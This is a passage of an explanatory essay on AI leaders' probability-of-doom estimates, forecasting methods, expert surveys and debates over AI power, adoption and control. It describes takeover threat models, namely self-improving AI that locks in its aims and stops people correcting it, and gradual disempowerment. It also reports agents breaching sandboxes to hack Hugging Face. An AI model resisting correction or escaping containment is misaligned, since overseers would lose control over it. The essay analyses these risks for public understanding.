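Axios explained p(doom) as the probability that AI destroys humanity, which would make Amodei's answer a 25% chance of extinction. TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'* called it the chance of a "society-ending disaster". Royle, writing the following August, added in brackets that the future meant "our existence". But Windows Central's *Anthropic CEO warns of a 25% chance that AI could threaten job* linked the number to job losses and security risks, which Amodei had discussed in the same conversation.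 Unemployment of 20% and human extinction would both be very bad, but they are different events.

It is unclear from Amodei's words whether he meant the narrow reading or the broader one. The case for the narrow reading is that VandeHei asked about doom, and Amodei did not say he was answering a different question.

The broad reading seems likelier because he usually groups these dangers together. In the 2023 podcast he added misuse by people and countries to failures of the models, and his 2026 essay on risk covers unemployment as well as machines that defy human control. His two percentages also add up to 100, leaving no middle category. Unless he was speaking loosely, the 25% has to include a long depression or a war that humanity recovers from, since these could hardly belong to the 75%.

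An invented breakdown shows how much could depend on this. Suppose that a chief executive's 25% consists of the following outcomes.

| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| Everyone dies | 5% |
| People survive but permanently lose control, to machines or to a dictator who commands them | 6% |
| An engineered plague or a cyberwar kills millions, and the world recovers | 7% |
| Mass unemployment brings decades of poverty and unrest | 7% |
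| **Things go "really, really badly"** | **25%** |

This executive could truthfully answer 25% if asked about AI going badly, 11% if asked about extinction or permanent disempowerment, and 5% if asked about extinction alone. A newspaper that reported a 25% chance of extinction would overstate her estimate fivefold. These are not Amodei's numbers, and his estimate for extinction could be anywhere from almost zero to 25%.

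The same vagueness makes it hard to see a trend. Amodei's figures rose from "10% or 20%" in 2023 to 25% in 2025, but this may not show growing alarm, because "go wrong" and "really, really badly" may not describe the same event. In June 2026 he let the old range of 10 to 25% stand, yet in the longer version of that Bloomberg interview, *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), he said he was "increasingly optimistic" about getting through the dangerous period. The range is wide enough that his estimate could have changed considerably without leaving it.

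In the same interview, Amodei complained that people cut his forecasts about jobs down to three-second clips of "doom is coming". He said he had only meant to give "an order of magnitude for how crazy things could be". His 25% is probably best read the same way, as a chance well above one in a thousand but not precise enough to distinguish 20% from 30%. His complaint about the clips is fair up to a point, but a speaker who attaches a precise-looking number to "really, really badly" makes it easy for others to supply their own idea of what would happen.

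### Probabilities for something that can happen only once

Even a p(doom) with a clear event and date can't be based on past frequencies, because there are no known cases of a planet building superintelligence. By contrast, when an insurer says that a driver has a 5% chance of an accident this year, she can point to thousands of similar drivers, about 5% of whom had one.

Many philosophers and statisticians hold that a probability can also be a degree of belief, meaning how strongly a person expects something to happen. The price that person would pay for a bet on it measures the strength of the belief, even if the event can happen only once.

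Nobody could collect winnings after human extinction, so someone betting on it can take the money first. If Carol puts the probability of extinction by 2036 at 20%, she could accept $100 today and promise to repay $125 in 2036 if humanity survives. She thinks there is an 80% chance she will have to repay, and 0.8 × $125 is $100, so she would consider the deal fair, ignoring interest. Someone who puts the probability at 1% would think she had promised to repay far too much.

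Imagine that somebody will draw one ball at random from an urn of 100, and everyone will die if it is black. Suppose Carol considers only the risk of death. If she would rather humanity faced AI than an urn with 30 black balls, but would rather it faced an urn with 10 black balls than AI, then her p(doom) is between 10% and 30%. This comparison gives her number a meaning even though AI can kill everyone only once.

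Shendruk calls p(doom), the estimated probability of an AI catastrophe, "a hunch with a percent sign". She argues that weather forecasts rest on physics and long records, and the odds of dying in a plane crash on more than a century of flights, but that no such record exists for extinction by AI. She quotes the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who write that people forecasting it "aren't drawing on any special knowledge, evidence, or models" that would make their hunches better than anyone else's. She also thinks that averaging many experts' guesses, as surveys of AI researchers do, doesn't help. Some people who give estimates agree with much of this. Hinton, who gives one himself, told CNN that anyone who does so is "really just making a wild guess".

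The objection is strong against anyone who treats 25% as a measurement. Forecasters of ordinary one-off events can build a track record. If someone gives 10% to each of 200 events, about 20 should happen, and we can count how many did. Nobody can build such a record on human extinction, and skill at predicting elections may not carry over to it. People who run AI companies learn early what the next model can do, which is relevant, but it helps them much less in judging whether a far more capable system would turn on people a decade later.

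Despite this objection, the numbers are still useful for judging coherence. When Hinton calls his estimate a gut feeling, he is still telling us what his gut feeling is. If the lack of a record discredits the warnings, it also discredits the promises, since no known civilisation has reached abundance by building superintelligence. Musk's 90% for a prosperous future is no better founded than his 10% for being replaced. Ibrahim is one of the few people who apply the same standard to both. She declined to guess at the chance of extinction, and when Royle raised Musk's prediction that money won't matter in 2036, she said, "I don't think we can really predict what a future state looks like."

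### Deciding without a number

An executive still has to judge the risk of catastrophe when she decides what to build, even though declining to give a figure may be more honest than inventing one. Suppose that stopping would leave the world as it is, and that she considers a catastrophe 19 times as bad as success would be good. Going ahead then makes sense only if the probability of catastrophe is below 5%, because at 5% a 95% chance of gaining one unit balances a 5% chance of losing 19. If she goes ahead, she is acting as if the risk were below 5%, even if she says that nobody can know it.

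An outsider usually can't infer a leader's probability of catastrophe from her decision without knowing how bad she thinks a catastrophe would be and what she thinks would happen if her company stopped. If rivals would carry on regardless, she has to compare the risk with her company in the race and the risk without it. She might stay because she puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% if her careful company drops out and 18% if it stays, even though 18% is far above 5%. Amodei reasons this way. In the Bloomberg interview, he argued that Anthropic's actions lower the chance of collapse more than they raise it, and he attributed the risk to the existence of many countries and many companies. Chang remarked that nobody would board a plane with a 25% chance of crashing. Amodei's answer depends on the claim that everyone is already exposed to the risk.

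We cannot conclude from OpenAI's work that Altman's private p(doom) is low. He may think the danger is small, or think it is large but hardly affected by what OpenAI does, or value the benefits enough to accept it. His ">0%" is consistent with all three. We can infer a little more from Ibrahim's actions. Her "not zero" would be true of a one-in-a-billion risk, but she also signed the extinction statement, which ranks the risk from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Hardly anyone would do that if they thought the risk was so small.

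## Expecting either a very good or a very bad outcome

Amodei put 25% on things going very badly and 75% on things going very well, leaving nothing for outcomes in between. Such a forecast is the best defence of leaders who both warn of catastrophe and promise abundance, because the warning and the promise each describe part of what they expect.

In a **two-peaked distribution**, also called bimodal, most of the probability lies on very good and very bad outcomes and little lies between. The simplest way to build one is as a mixture. The forecaster decides how likely each of two cases is and how good life would be in each, then combines them:

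overall forecast = *w* × (spread of outcomes in the bad case) + (1 − *w*) × (spread of outcomes in the good case)

Suppose we score futures from 0, where everyone is dead, to 100, where everyone enjoys abundance. A forecaster who puts 25% on 0 and 75% on 100 has a mean of 0.25 × 0 + 0.75 × 100 = 75, but she thinks a score of 75 is impossible. A second forecaster, who is sure the score will be between 70 and 80, could have the same mean. The second has no reason to warn of extinction or promise utopia, but the first has reason to do both, and she would mislead people if she told them only her mean.

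The mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) writes in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* that if mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million. That figure is an average, and there is no future in which their work saves eight million people. Their work almost certainly makes no difference, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that it saves everybody.

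A forecast that combines a good case and a bad case may still have only one peak. Suppose the two cases are equally likely, and each has a bell-shaped spread, with the bad case centred on a score of 30 and the good case on 70. If each bell has a standard deviation of 10 points, the forecast has two peaks with a dip at 50. If the standard deviation is 25 points, the bells merge into one broad hump, and 50 becomes the most likely score. Two equal bells give two peaks only if their centres are more than two standard deviations apart. So a leader who is very unsure how good the good case would be, or how bad the bad one, may in fact be expecting something in the middle.

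### A limit on promises

When someone expects either a very good or a very bad outcome, the probability they give the bad one still limits how confidently they can promise the good one. Dana, an imaginary chief executive, thinks there is a 25% chance that a catastrophe will end medical research before anyone cures cancer. She can put the chance of a cure at 75% at most, and only if she is certain that someone would find one if the catastrophe didn't happen.

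Because Dana puts the chance of catastrophe at 25%, she claims too much if she says that AI will cure cancer. She can say with any degree of confidence that AI will cure cancer *if we avoid a catastrophe*, since the 25% doesn't affect how likely a cure is in that case. Musk's prediction of a world without jobs is unconditional, while Amodei's promises of cures are conditional.

A speaker who puts the risk of catastrophe at one in four can't expect listeners to fill in the condition for themselves. Nobody accuses people of overconfidence when they say "see you on Monday" without adding "unless one of us dies", because that risk is tiny.

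The limit also depends on timing, because only a catastrophe that comes before the cure can prevent it. If Dana's estimate covered the whole century and she expected the cure in 2035, only the risk before then would lower the limit. If 5 of her 25 percentage points fell before 2035, she could put the cure at up to 95%. If 20 did, the limit would be 80%. Her promise and her warning could both come true if the catastrophe followed the cure, just as the end of the world follows the great companies in Altman's 2015 remark.

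Timing does little to reconcile the promises and warnings of leaders who expect the same powerful systems to bring both the cures and the danger. Amodei allows 5 to 10 years of research for the cures after powerful AI arrives, but the dangers in his 2026 essay begin when it arrives. Much of the risk would therefore come before the cures.

The limit is looser if some catastrophes leave medicine intact. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment as existential catastrophes. A dictator or machine that permanently took control of humanity might still let people have cancer drugs. If 10 of Dana's original 25 percentage points were for such futures, she could give the cure a probability of up to 85%, though few people would call every future with a cure a success.

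### Forecasts that can fail

A coherent statement may still be uninformative. One way to check is to ask how it could be scored afterwards. Forecasters often use the **Brier score**, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A 25% forecast of catastrophe scores (1 − 0.25)², or 0.5625, if the catastrophe happens, and 0.25², or 0.0625, if it doesn't.

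Under the Brier score, forecasters expect the lowest penalty when they report the probability they believe. Someone who believes a bad outcome has a 25% chance, and says so, expects a penalty of 0.25 × 0.5625 + 0.75 × 0.0625, or about 0.19. If she says 5% to sound reassuring, she expects about 0.23, and if she says 50% to sound alarming, she expects 0.25.

The forecast "It could go either way" can't be scored for accuracy because it gives no probability. Altman gave this kind of answer in January 2023, when he described an unbelievably good case and a "lights out" case. His answer was coherent, but he could claim to have been right after almost any outcome.

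A forecast needs a date and an event that somebody can check, as well as a percentage. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a regular survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", who have unusually good records in forecasting contests. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) defines a catastrophe as an event that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. That definition leaves out a loss of control in which nobody dies, but it can be checked because deaths can be counted. The panel also forecast smaller disasters, in which AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert put the chance of such a disaster by the end of 2050 at 62%.

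Whether a forecast counts as correct can depend on its exact wording. The median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the American government suspended foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models. The institute ruled that this did not count, because Anthropic had already released the models.

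Conditional promises are harder to score because the forecast is void if the condition fails. That is fair if everyone agreed beforehand what would count as failure. But a leader who promises abundance "if the risks are handled", and decides only later whether they were, can excuse any disappointment by saying they weren't. A conditional promise is more coherent than an unconditional one, but it is also easier to protect from evidence. Leaders who want credit for it should say in advance what would count as handling the risks.

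Epoch AI, a research group, checked people's predictions about AI progress in 2025. The median predictions on tests related to AI research were mostly accurate. Three-quarters of the forecasters also gave more than a 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to extremely bad outcomes. Their accuracy is a reason to listen to them about next year's systems, but it doesn't show that they are right about extinction.

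### Why there might be little in between

Anyone who expects either a very good or a very bad outcome also needs to explain why an outcome in between is unlikely. Most technologies have had mixed effects, and a forecaster who knew nothing else about AI might expect the same of it.

The usual reason for expecting one extreme or the other combines a threshold with lock-in. The threshold is the point at which AI systems can do AI research without people, and recursive self-improvement begins. The aims of the first such systems would then be locked in, because their much more powerful successors would pursue the same aims. It could therefore matter enormously whether those aims were the ones the developers intended.

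Lock-in means the result is permanent. Nobody can reverse extinction, and a superintelligence with its own aims could stop people from correcting it. A well-aligned one might cure diseases and help people prevent anyone from building a dangerous rival. On this argument, the world's present situation will not last long, and a small change decides whether the outcome is very good or very bad.

Many researchers take the threshold seriously. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, and 20 of them named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. The interviewees broadly agreed that AI would gradually turn from an assistant into an autonomous developer, but disagreed about what would happen next. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers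 at the leading companies. The company researchers may know more about what the newest systems can do, or they may be more inclined to believe their own work is important.

Even if explosive growth is possible, the argument has a gap. Permanence does not by itself favour the extremes, since the world could also get stuck with a mediocre outcome, such as a stable oligarchy that keeps most people comfortable but powerless to change anything important. A threshold without lock-in would let people recover from a bad start. A forecaster who expects either a very good or a very bad outcome therefore has to believe in both the threshold and lock-in, and also explain why a mediocre result would not last.

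### The case for middle outcomes

Slow adoption is one reason to expect a less extreme outcome. An AI system might design a drug in a day, but doctors still have to test it, factories have to make it and clinics have to deliver it. People who see AI as a normal technology expect such steps to take decades.

In *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel in June and July 2026 about AI's benefits. Some questions assumed rapid progress, with AI matching or surpassing the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by 2030. That assumption is at least as strong as Amodei's country of geniuses, but the experts' forecasts are much more modest than his. Their median forecast for American life expectancy in 2100 was 95 years, up from 79 now. Amodei suggested about 150 years, after 5 to 10 years of powerful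 AI. The median expert thought tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria would still kill 500,000 people in 2050, compared with about 2.5 million in 2023. Many panellists pointed out that poverty and weak health systems keep these deaths high, and doubted that new treatments would change that soon.

The experts also expected unequal gains. With rapid progress, the median expert forecast growth of 5% a year in advanced economies in 2050, more than double the recent rate. The forecast for developing economies was close to 6%, about what they achieved in the 2000s. Some panellists feared that robots would bring manufacturing back to rich countries, so that poor countries could no longer develop through it as they have in the past. Forecasters also didn't expect people to feel much better about their lives. People worldwide rated their lives 5.44 out of 10 on average in 2025, and most of the median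 forecasts for 2040 were between 5.5 and 5.6, whether AI progressed quickly or slowly.

Bad outcomes can be moderate too. The 350 experts in a 2026 survey by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, named disruption to jobs, democratic decline and AI companies' power over their regulators among their top concerns. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert thought that, if AI progress is rapid, there is a roughly 25% chance that two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies will become authoritarian by 2040. That would be a disaster for hundreds of millions of people, but countries have recovered from dictatorship before.

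Gradual loss of influence is harder to place. Companies and governments might hand over one decision after another to AI systems because the systems decide better, until people have little say left, without ever crossing a sudden threshold. The result belongs in the middle if the process stops halfway or people reverse it, but at the bad peak if the loss becomes complete and permanent, which would be a catastrophe. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* puts gradual permanent disempowerment on a separate branch from sudden disaster because a forecaster who adds up only the sudden disasters will miss it.

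An outcome between the two extremes therefore looks fairly likely for the next few decades, when hospitals, factories and governments will limit how fast anything changes. It is less certain over a century or more, because a world that has adapted slowly to AI could still reach a threshold later. A leader could expect messy progress until 2040 and one of the two extremes after that, but she would have to stop promising utopia within ten years.

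### What researchers said in 2023

AI researchers' forecasts show whether it is unusual to expect both extremes. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports what was then the largest survey of AI researchers, which the research group AI Impacts ran in October 2023. The group invited researchers who had published at six leading venues the year before and offered them $50 to take part. The invitations reached 18,459 working addresses, and 2,778 people (15%) answered. To keep the survey short, the group gave each person a random selection of questions.

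AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) asked respondents to assume that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and then to divide 100% among five possible long-run effects on humanity. 2,704 people answered the question.

| Effect on humanity | Median answer | Mean answer |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely good, such as a fast improvement in people's lives | 10% | 23% |
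| On balance good | 25% | 29% |
| Roughly neutral | 20% | 21% |
| On balance bad | 15% | 18% |
| Extremely bad, such as human extinction | 5% | 9% |

Grace and colleagues found that 64% of respondents gave a nonzero probability to both an extremely good and an extremely bad outcome. About 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to something as bad as extinction. Among the pessimists, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good outcome. Leaders who express both hope and fear are therefore expressing a common view in the field.

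But the average answer has only one peak, at "on balance good". Respondents gave an average of 68% to the three middle outcomes combined, while Amodei gave them nothing. Only one respondent in ten gave 25% or more to outcomes as bad as extinction. If Amodei's 25% refers to outcomes that bad, he is more worried than most of these researchers were, and also far more hopeful than their average.

As a group, the researchers were not fully coherent either. When Grace and colleagues asked how likely AI advances were to cause extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, the median answer was 5% and the mean 16.2%. They asked other respondents how likely this was to happen *because people could not control advanced AI*. This probability can't be higher than the first, because loss of control is only one way the outcome could happen, but the median answer was 10% and the mean 19.4%.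 Different people answered the two questions, so no individual was inconsistent, but the gap is too large to be due to chance differences between the groups, and the 2022 survey had a similar one. Naming a cause seems to make an event easier to imagine, which makes it feel more likely.

In the journal version of the paper, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) note that researchers' median probability of an extremely good outcome also fell, from 20% in 2016 to 10% in 2022, and stayed there in 2023. The median for an extremely bad outcome was 5% in all three surveys.

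### What an average can hide

The average of many forecasts can have two peaks even when no single forecast does. If three researchers are certain of paradise and a fourth is certain of extinction, their average forecast is 75% for paradise and 25% for extinction. Nobody in the group holds that view, so none of them should both promise paradise and warn of extinction.

Something like this may explain a result from 2012 and 2013, when the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom put a similar question to several groups. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* reports that people from a conference on artificial general intelligence gave an average of 28% to an extremely good outcome and 24% to existential catastrophe, but only 12% to an outcome that was bad on balance. This looks two-peaked, which could mean that the typical participant expected one extreme or the other, or that the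 conference attracted both enthusiasts and doomsayers; we can't tell which from the averages alone. The most-cited AI researchers gave their largest share, 40%, to an outcome that was good on balance and only 8% to catastrophe.

Some forecasters are one-sided. In a 2019 survey of machine-learning researchers, published as *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), 11% of respondents put all their probability on good outcomes. An average can also hide forecasts that put most of the probability on the two extremes. Some people in the 2023 survey may well have made such forecasts, which the average would not reveal if a larger number expected something moderate. Surveys can show that other people have both hopes and fears, but not that a leader's fit together, because that depends on the leader's own probabilities.

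### Newer surveys

AI researchers' opinion has probably moved towards caution since October 2023, although the two surveys that suggest this asked different people different questions. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 35% of those asked said that slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 38% preferred faster progress. AI Impacts repeated its survey in 2024, but its *FAQ* on the method described the results as "coming soon". In November 2026, Sandle reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in another survey favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI.

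Survey results depend heavily on who answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of people at Harvard University, taken just before they heard a talk on the subject. Their mean probability of extinction or severe disempowerment was 50.5%, about three times the researchers' 16.2% on a nearly identical question. People who worry about extinction are presumably more likely to attend such a talk. Surveys of researchers may be skewed in the opposite direction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that they may include too many people who are optimistic about what the field can achieve.

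The Forecasting Research Institute's panel avoids some of these problems by questioning the same people repeatedly. In the spring of 2026, for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the institute asked them how large AI's impact would be by 2040. On average, experts gave a 35% chance to an impact like electricity's, 24% to one like agriculture's, and 11% to one like the rise of humans. These figures measure the size of the impact, not whether it will be good or bad. Still, electricity transformed daily life without bringing utopia or extinction, so the answer experts considered most likely is consistent with a middle outcome.

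The panel expects both greater risk and greater benefits if AI progresses quickly. The median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if progress to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. Rapid progress also raises the forecast for American life expectancy in 2100 from 85 years to 95. Being confident that AI will soon be extremely powerful is therefore a reason both to worry more and to hope for more.

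## The shared premise that AI will be immensely powerful

The leaders' warnings and promises both depend on AI becoming immensely powerful. For example, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says in a single passage that AI that can build its own successors could bring enormous good in science and healthcare, and that it might also increase the risk that humans lose control.

1. AI will soon be better than people at most intellectual work.
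2. Anything that much better at intellectual work can transform the world, since people used their intellects to invent vaccines, run armies and build power stations.
3. So the best and worst outcomes of AI are both extreme.

If AI will be immensely powerful, a great deal is at stake, but nobody can infer from its power alone whether to expect catastrophe or abundance. A system that understands cells well enough to cure any cancer probably understands them well enough to design a plague. To predict either outcome, a leader also needs to make assumptions about who controls the system, what they use it for and who benefits.

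| Who controls the AI | What it is for | Who benefits | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Its own aims | Perhaps nobody | Probably a catastrophe |
| A small group, permanently | Keeping the group in power | The group | A catastrophe, since everyone else loses power for good |
| People who answer to the public | Medicine, energy and science | Mostly the AI's owners | Great wealth, but not abundance for everyone |
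| People who answer to the public | Medicine, energy and science | Everyone | Abundance |

People who agree about AI's power often disagree about control. Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), a sceptic's talk, summarises the pessimists' premise that a hyperintelligent machine would pursue its own goals at people's expense. Amodei's 2024 essay on cures assumes an equally powerful AI that is aligned.

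Suppose a chief executive named Elena thinks AI has a 50% chance of becoming this powerful. If it does, she thinks people have a 90% chance of keeping control of it. If they keep control, she thinks they have a 90% chance of using it well, and if they use it well, a 90% chance of sharing the benefits. Assume that losing control or failing to use AI well always ends in catastrophe. She should then put the probability of abundance at 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 36%, and the probability of catastrophe at 0.5 × (1 − 0.9 × 0.9), or 9.5%.

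If a sceptic persuades Elena that AI has only a 10% chance of becoming immensely powerful, her probability of abundance falls to about 7% and her probability of catastrophe to about 2%, each a fifth of what it was. She therefore can't use doubts about AI's power to drop the warning and keep the promise. Someone who promises abundance without warning of catastrophe, as Andreessen does, has to reject the pessimists' premise about control instead.

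### Whether AI will outdo people at most intellectual work

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, denies that superhuman AI is about to arrive. In Seoul on 12 October 2026, he called an AI takeover science fiction (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*). He said that outside mathematics and software, today's AI replays knowledge people have already accumulated. He thinks it understands the physical world too poorly, and that robots will need a new kind of system that can predict what happens next. His company, AMI Labs, is developing such systems, so he has a commercial interest in this view, though he held it before he founded AMI Labs.

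He also argued that AI improves gradually, field by field, so a superhuman system cannot suddenly appear and rule humanity. Gradual progress would give people more time to notice and fix problems, but it doesn't limit how capable AI eventually becomes.

Another sceptic, Newport (2026), went further in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, writing that nobody knows how to build a superintelligent machine, or even whether one is possible. He dismissed the companies' hope that their models will work out the missing steps themselves, calling it an idea from the 1960s that lets people avoid the technical details.

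Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning, attacked Hinton's reasoning in *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, an interview with Cerf (2026). According to Jordan, Hinton believes that science has worked out how the brain learns, that engineers can reproduce this in silicon, and that many copies could pool what they learn and improve exponentially. Jordan finds none of these steps credible. He may be right about the brain, but the premise that AI will be immensely powerful doesn't depend on understanding the brain. Developers train today's models without a settled theory of how brains work, and judge them by what they can do.

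AI models had become much more capable by the end of 2026. In September, OpenAI announced that an internal model had shown that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down in a finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid (Guillen 2026, *Happy, those able to know the causes of things*). In November, Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. They wrote the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and Anthropic then used Claude to shorten it from 17.4 million lines to 76,000 (Mowshowitz 2026, *AI #196*).

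A model can't prove the Riemann hypothesis just by repeating what people know, because nobody knew a proof. LeCun had made an exception for mathematics, but Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University had made a broader claim. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a conference talk that July, Narayanan (2026) allowed for a few counterexamples in narrow areas but said that language models seemed nowhere close to the "Eureka moments" of great human discoveries. That judgement looked out of date within months, at least in mathematics.

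His account of where AI does well has proved more accurate. He said that AI is much better at tasks whose results somebody can verify. A computer can check a proof, so a model can make a huge number of attempts and learn which ones work. There is no equivalent test for whether a company has chosen the right product or a diplomat has made the right concession. The proofs are therefore strong evidence for the first premise in fields where answers are easy to check, but weaker evidence about other intellectual work.

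Some people who expect superintelligence soon also see this gap. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects it by 2030, but in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) he says it is "totally wrong" to look at GPT-6 and conclude that it can automate all white-collar work, because current models lack basic abilities to learn. Others expect faster change. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that forecasters shortened their estimates in November, after the research group METR published a report on AI research speeding up. Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, warned that AI systems might take over within 6 to 12 months.

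### Whether such ability would quickly transform the world

The results of 2026 do not settle the second premise, because proving the Riemann hypothesis doesn't make a clinical trial any shorter. Narayanan and his colleague Sayash Kapoor made the best-known argument against a rapid transformation in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They count electricity and the internet as "normal" too, so the word doesn't mean trivial. They object that utopian and dystopian visions both tend to treat AI as "akin to a separate species".

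Narayanan compares AI's eventual effect to that of the Industrial Revolution, but expects it to take decades. Once a model gains an ability, people still have to build it into products, connect it to existing systems, reorganise their work around it and change the rules that forbid its use. The historian Vinsel (2026), in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, similarly said in November that people were adopting AI "in the most normal way imaginable".

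Unreliability also slows adoption. An AI agent with 70% accuracy might always succeed at the same 70% of tasks, in which case a company can safely give it those tasks. Or it might fail unpredictably 30% of the time at every task, which makes it nearly useless for unsupervised work. In his July talk, Narayanan said his team had tested models released by three leading companies over about two years and found that capability rose dramatically, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. Those tests predate the newest models of autumn 2026.

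Software shows how the parts of a job that AI doesn't speed up can limit the benefit. Narayanan estimated that writing and debugging code was only about a third of a software engineer's work. The rest is deciding what to build, testing it, delivering it and taking responsibility for it. Even if AI did the coding instantly, a project would still take two-thirds as long, so the team would be only 1.5 times as fast. In a September reply to Anthropic's figures on automation, Narayanan wrote that AI now writes nearly all the code at many companies, but they ship software only moderately faster.

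The pseudonymous blogger theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, replies that the dispute depends entirely on whether AI will eventually do everything a human can, only better. Developers could pay people to be recorded doing any task, then train the next model on the recordings. If that works, AI will take over the other two-thirds of the engineer's job, and the limit of 1.5 will no longer apply.

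But some delays don't depend on human ability. Narayanan pointed out that clinical trials often need thousands of patients and take 10 to 15 years. In 2024, Amodei also allowed for slow trials, but they disagree about how much AI can shorten the delay. If new drugs still needed 10 to 15 years of trials, hardly any AI-invented drugs would reach patients within Amodei's timeframe of 5 to 10 years.

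Narayanan thinks other tasks have limits that no intelligence can remove. Chaos makes it impossible to predict the weather precisely a year ahead, and he believes a surprising number of tasks are like that. This is a good argument against expecting a superintelligence to be all-powerful. It does less to weaken the warnings, because an AI system much better than people at hacking or persuasion could be very dangerous even if it couldn't predict the weather.

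Slow adoption also delays AI's benefits more than it protects people from misuse. In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledged in the newsletter *AI as Normal Technology* that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. They wanted governments to strengthen society's defences rather than rely on stopping companies from releasing models. Nuclear weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to get, but the main techniques for building AI are widely known, and a hostile state can match the best models within months.

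Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #197*, reported that American security agencies had issued a joint statement in early December on advances in cryptography and cybersecurity. Amazon, Apple, Google, OpenAI and other companies joined the government in urging a rapid switch to encryption that quantum computers cannot break. Mowshowitz warned that AI would crack things nobody had thought of in advance. An attacker can use a new way to break codes as soon as he has it, but every bank and hospital has to replace its own encryption.

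Elena's probabilities of abundance and catastrophe fell by the same proportion because she assumed that both required the same enormously powerful AI. But a terrorist could cause a disaster with a much weaker system. Anyone persuaded that AI is a normal technology should therefore lower their hopes of rapid abundance more than their fear of misuse.

### Whether people would keep control

In July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), LeCun said such incidents were "totally preventable". He said the agents were doing what people had asked, but the sandboxes meant to contain them were "leaky and horribly designed". Jordan also blamed bad engineering and said chemical engineers would never let explosions happen just to see how bad they could get.

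That explanation may be correct, but it doesn't refute the warnings. An agent that breaks into another company while following instructions is a small example of what Altman feared in 2015. Even if such accidents can be prevented, someone has to prevent them, and LeCun himself thinks many AI companies lack a basic understanding of cybersecurity.

Narayanan is more concerned with what people allow AI to do than with AI's own aims. In his view, a future in which AI systems own companies and hire and fire people would be dystopian even if the systems were aligned, because people would have given up their dignity and democratic control. He thinks governments can prevent it. But he accepts that people could lose control if AI developed its successors entirely on its own, and he wants regulators to focus on that risk. His disagreement with the leaders is therefore narrower than the word "normal"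 suggests. He rejects their view of how easily AI research turns into superintelligence and wealth, but shares their concern about fully autonomous self-improvement.

### Doom and salvation as one story

Some critics reject the idea that AI will either save or destroy humanity. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres trace it to seven overlapping movements, which they call TESCREAL. According to DAIR's *TESCREAL*, a page from the research institute Gebru founded, the letters stand for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalist ideology, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists, extropians, singularitarians and cosmists hope in various ways that technology will take people beyond their present bodies and minds. Rationalists try to reason better, effective altruists try to do the most good with limited money and time, and longtermists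 give great weight to people not yet born.

Gebru and Torres argue that the values behind the race to build human-level AI come from twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. They say that racism, ableism and other eugenicist attitudes remain widespread in the movement behind this race, and that its members use the language of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" to escape accountability. They urge researchers to build systems for well-defined tasks instead, because people can develop safety rules for those.

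In a related complaint in The Intercept, *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, Natasha Lennard (2026) describes a story "thick with theological overtones", in which humanity approaches a threshold that leads to destruction or salvation. According to Religion News Service, religious prophets say some people will be spared if they are faithful, and AI's prophets likewise say some will be spared if developers align AI with human values. The Social Science Research Council finds another parallel in the upheaval that precedes a new Eden. This fits Amodei's "rite of passage" well but Altman's 2023 answer less well, because Altman described "lights out" and abundance as alternatives, not successive stages.

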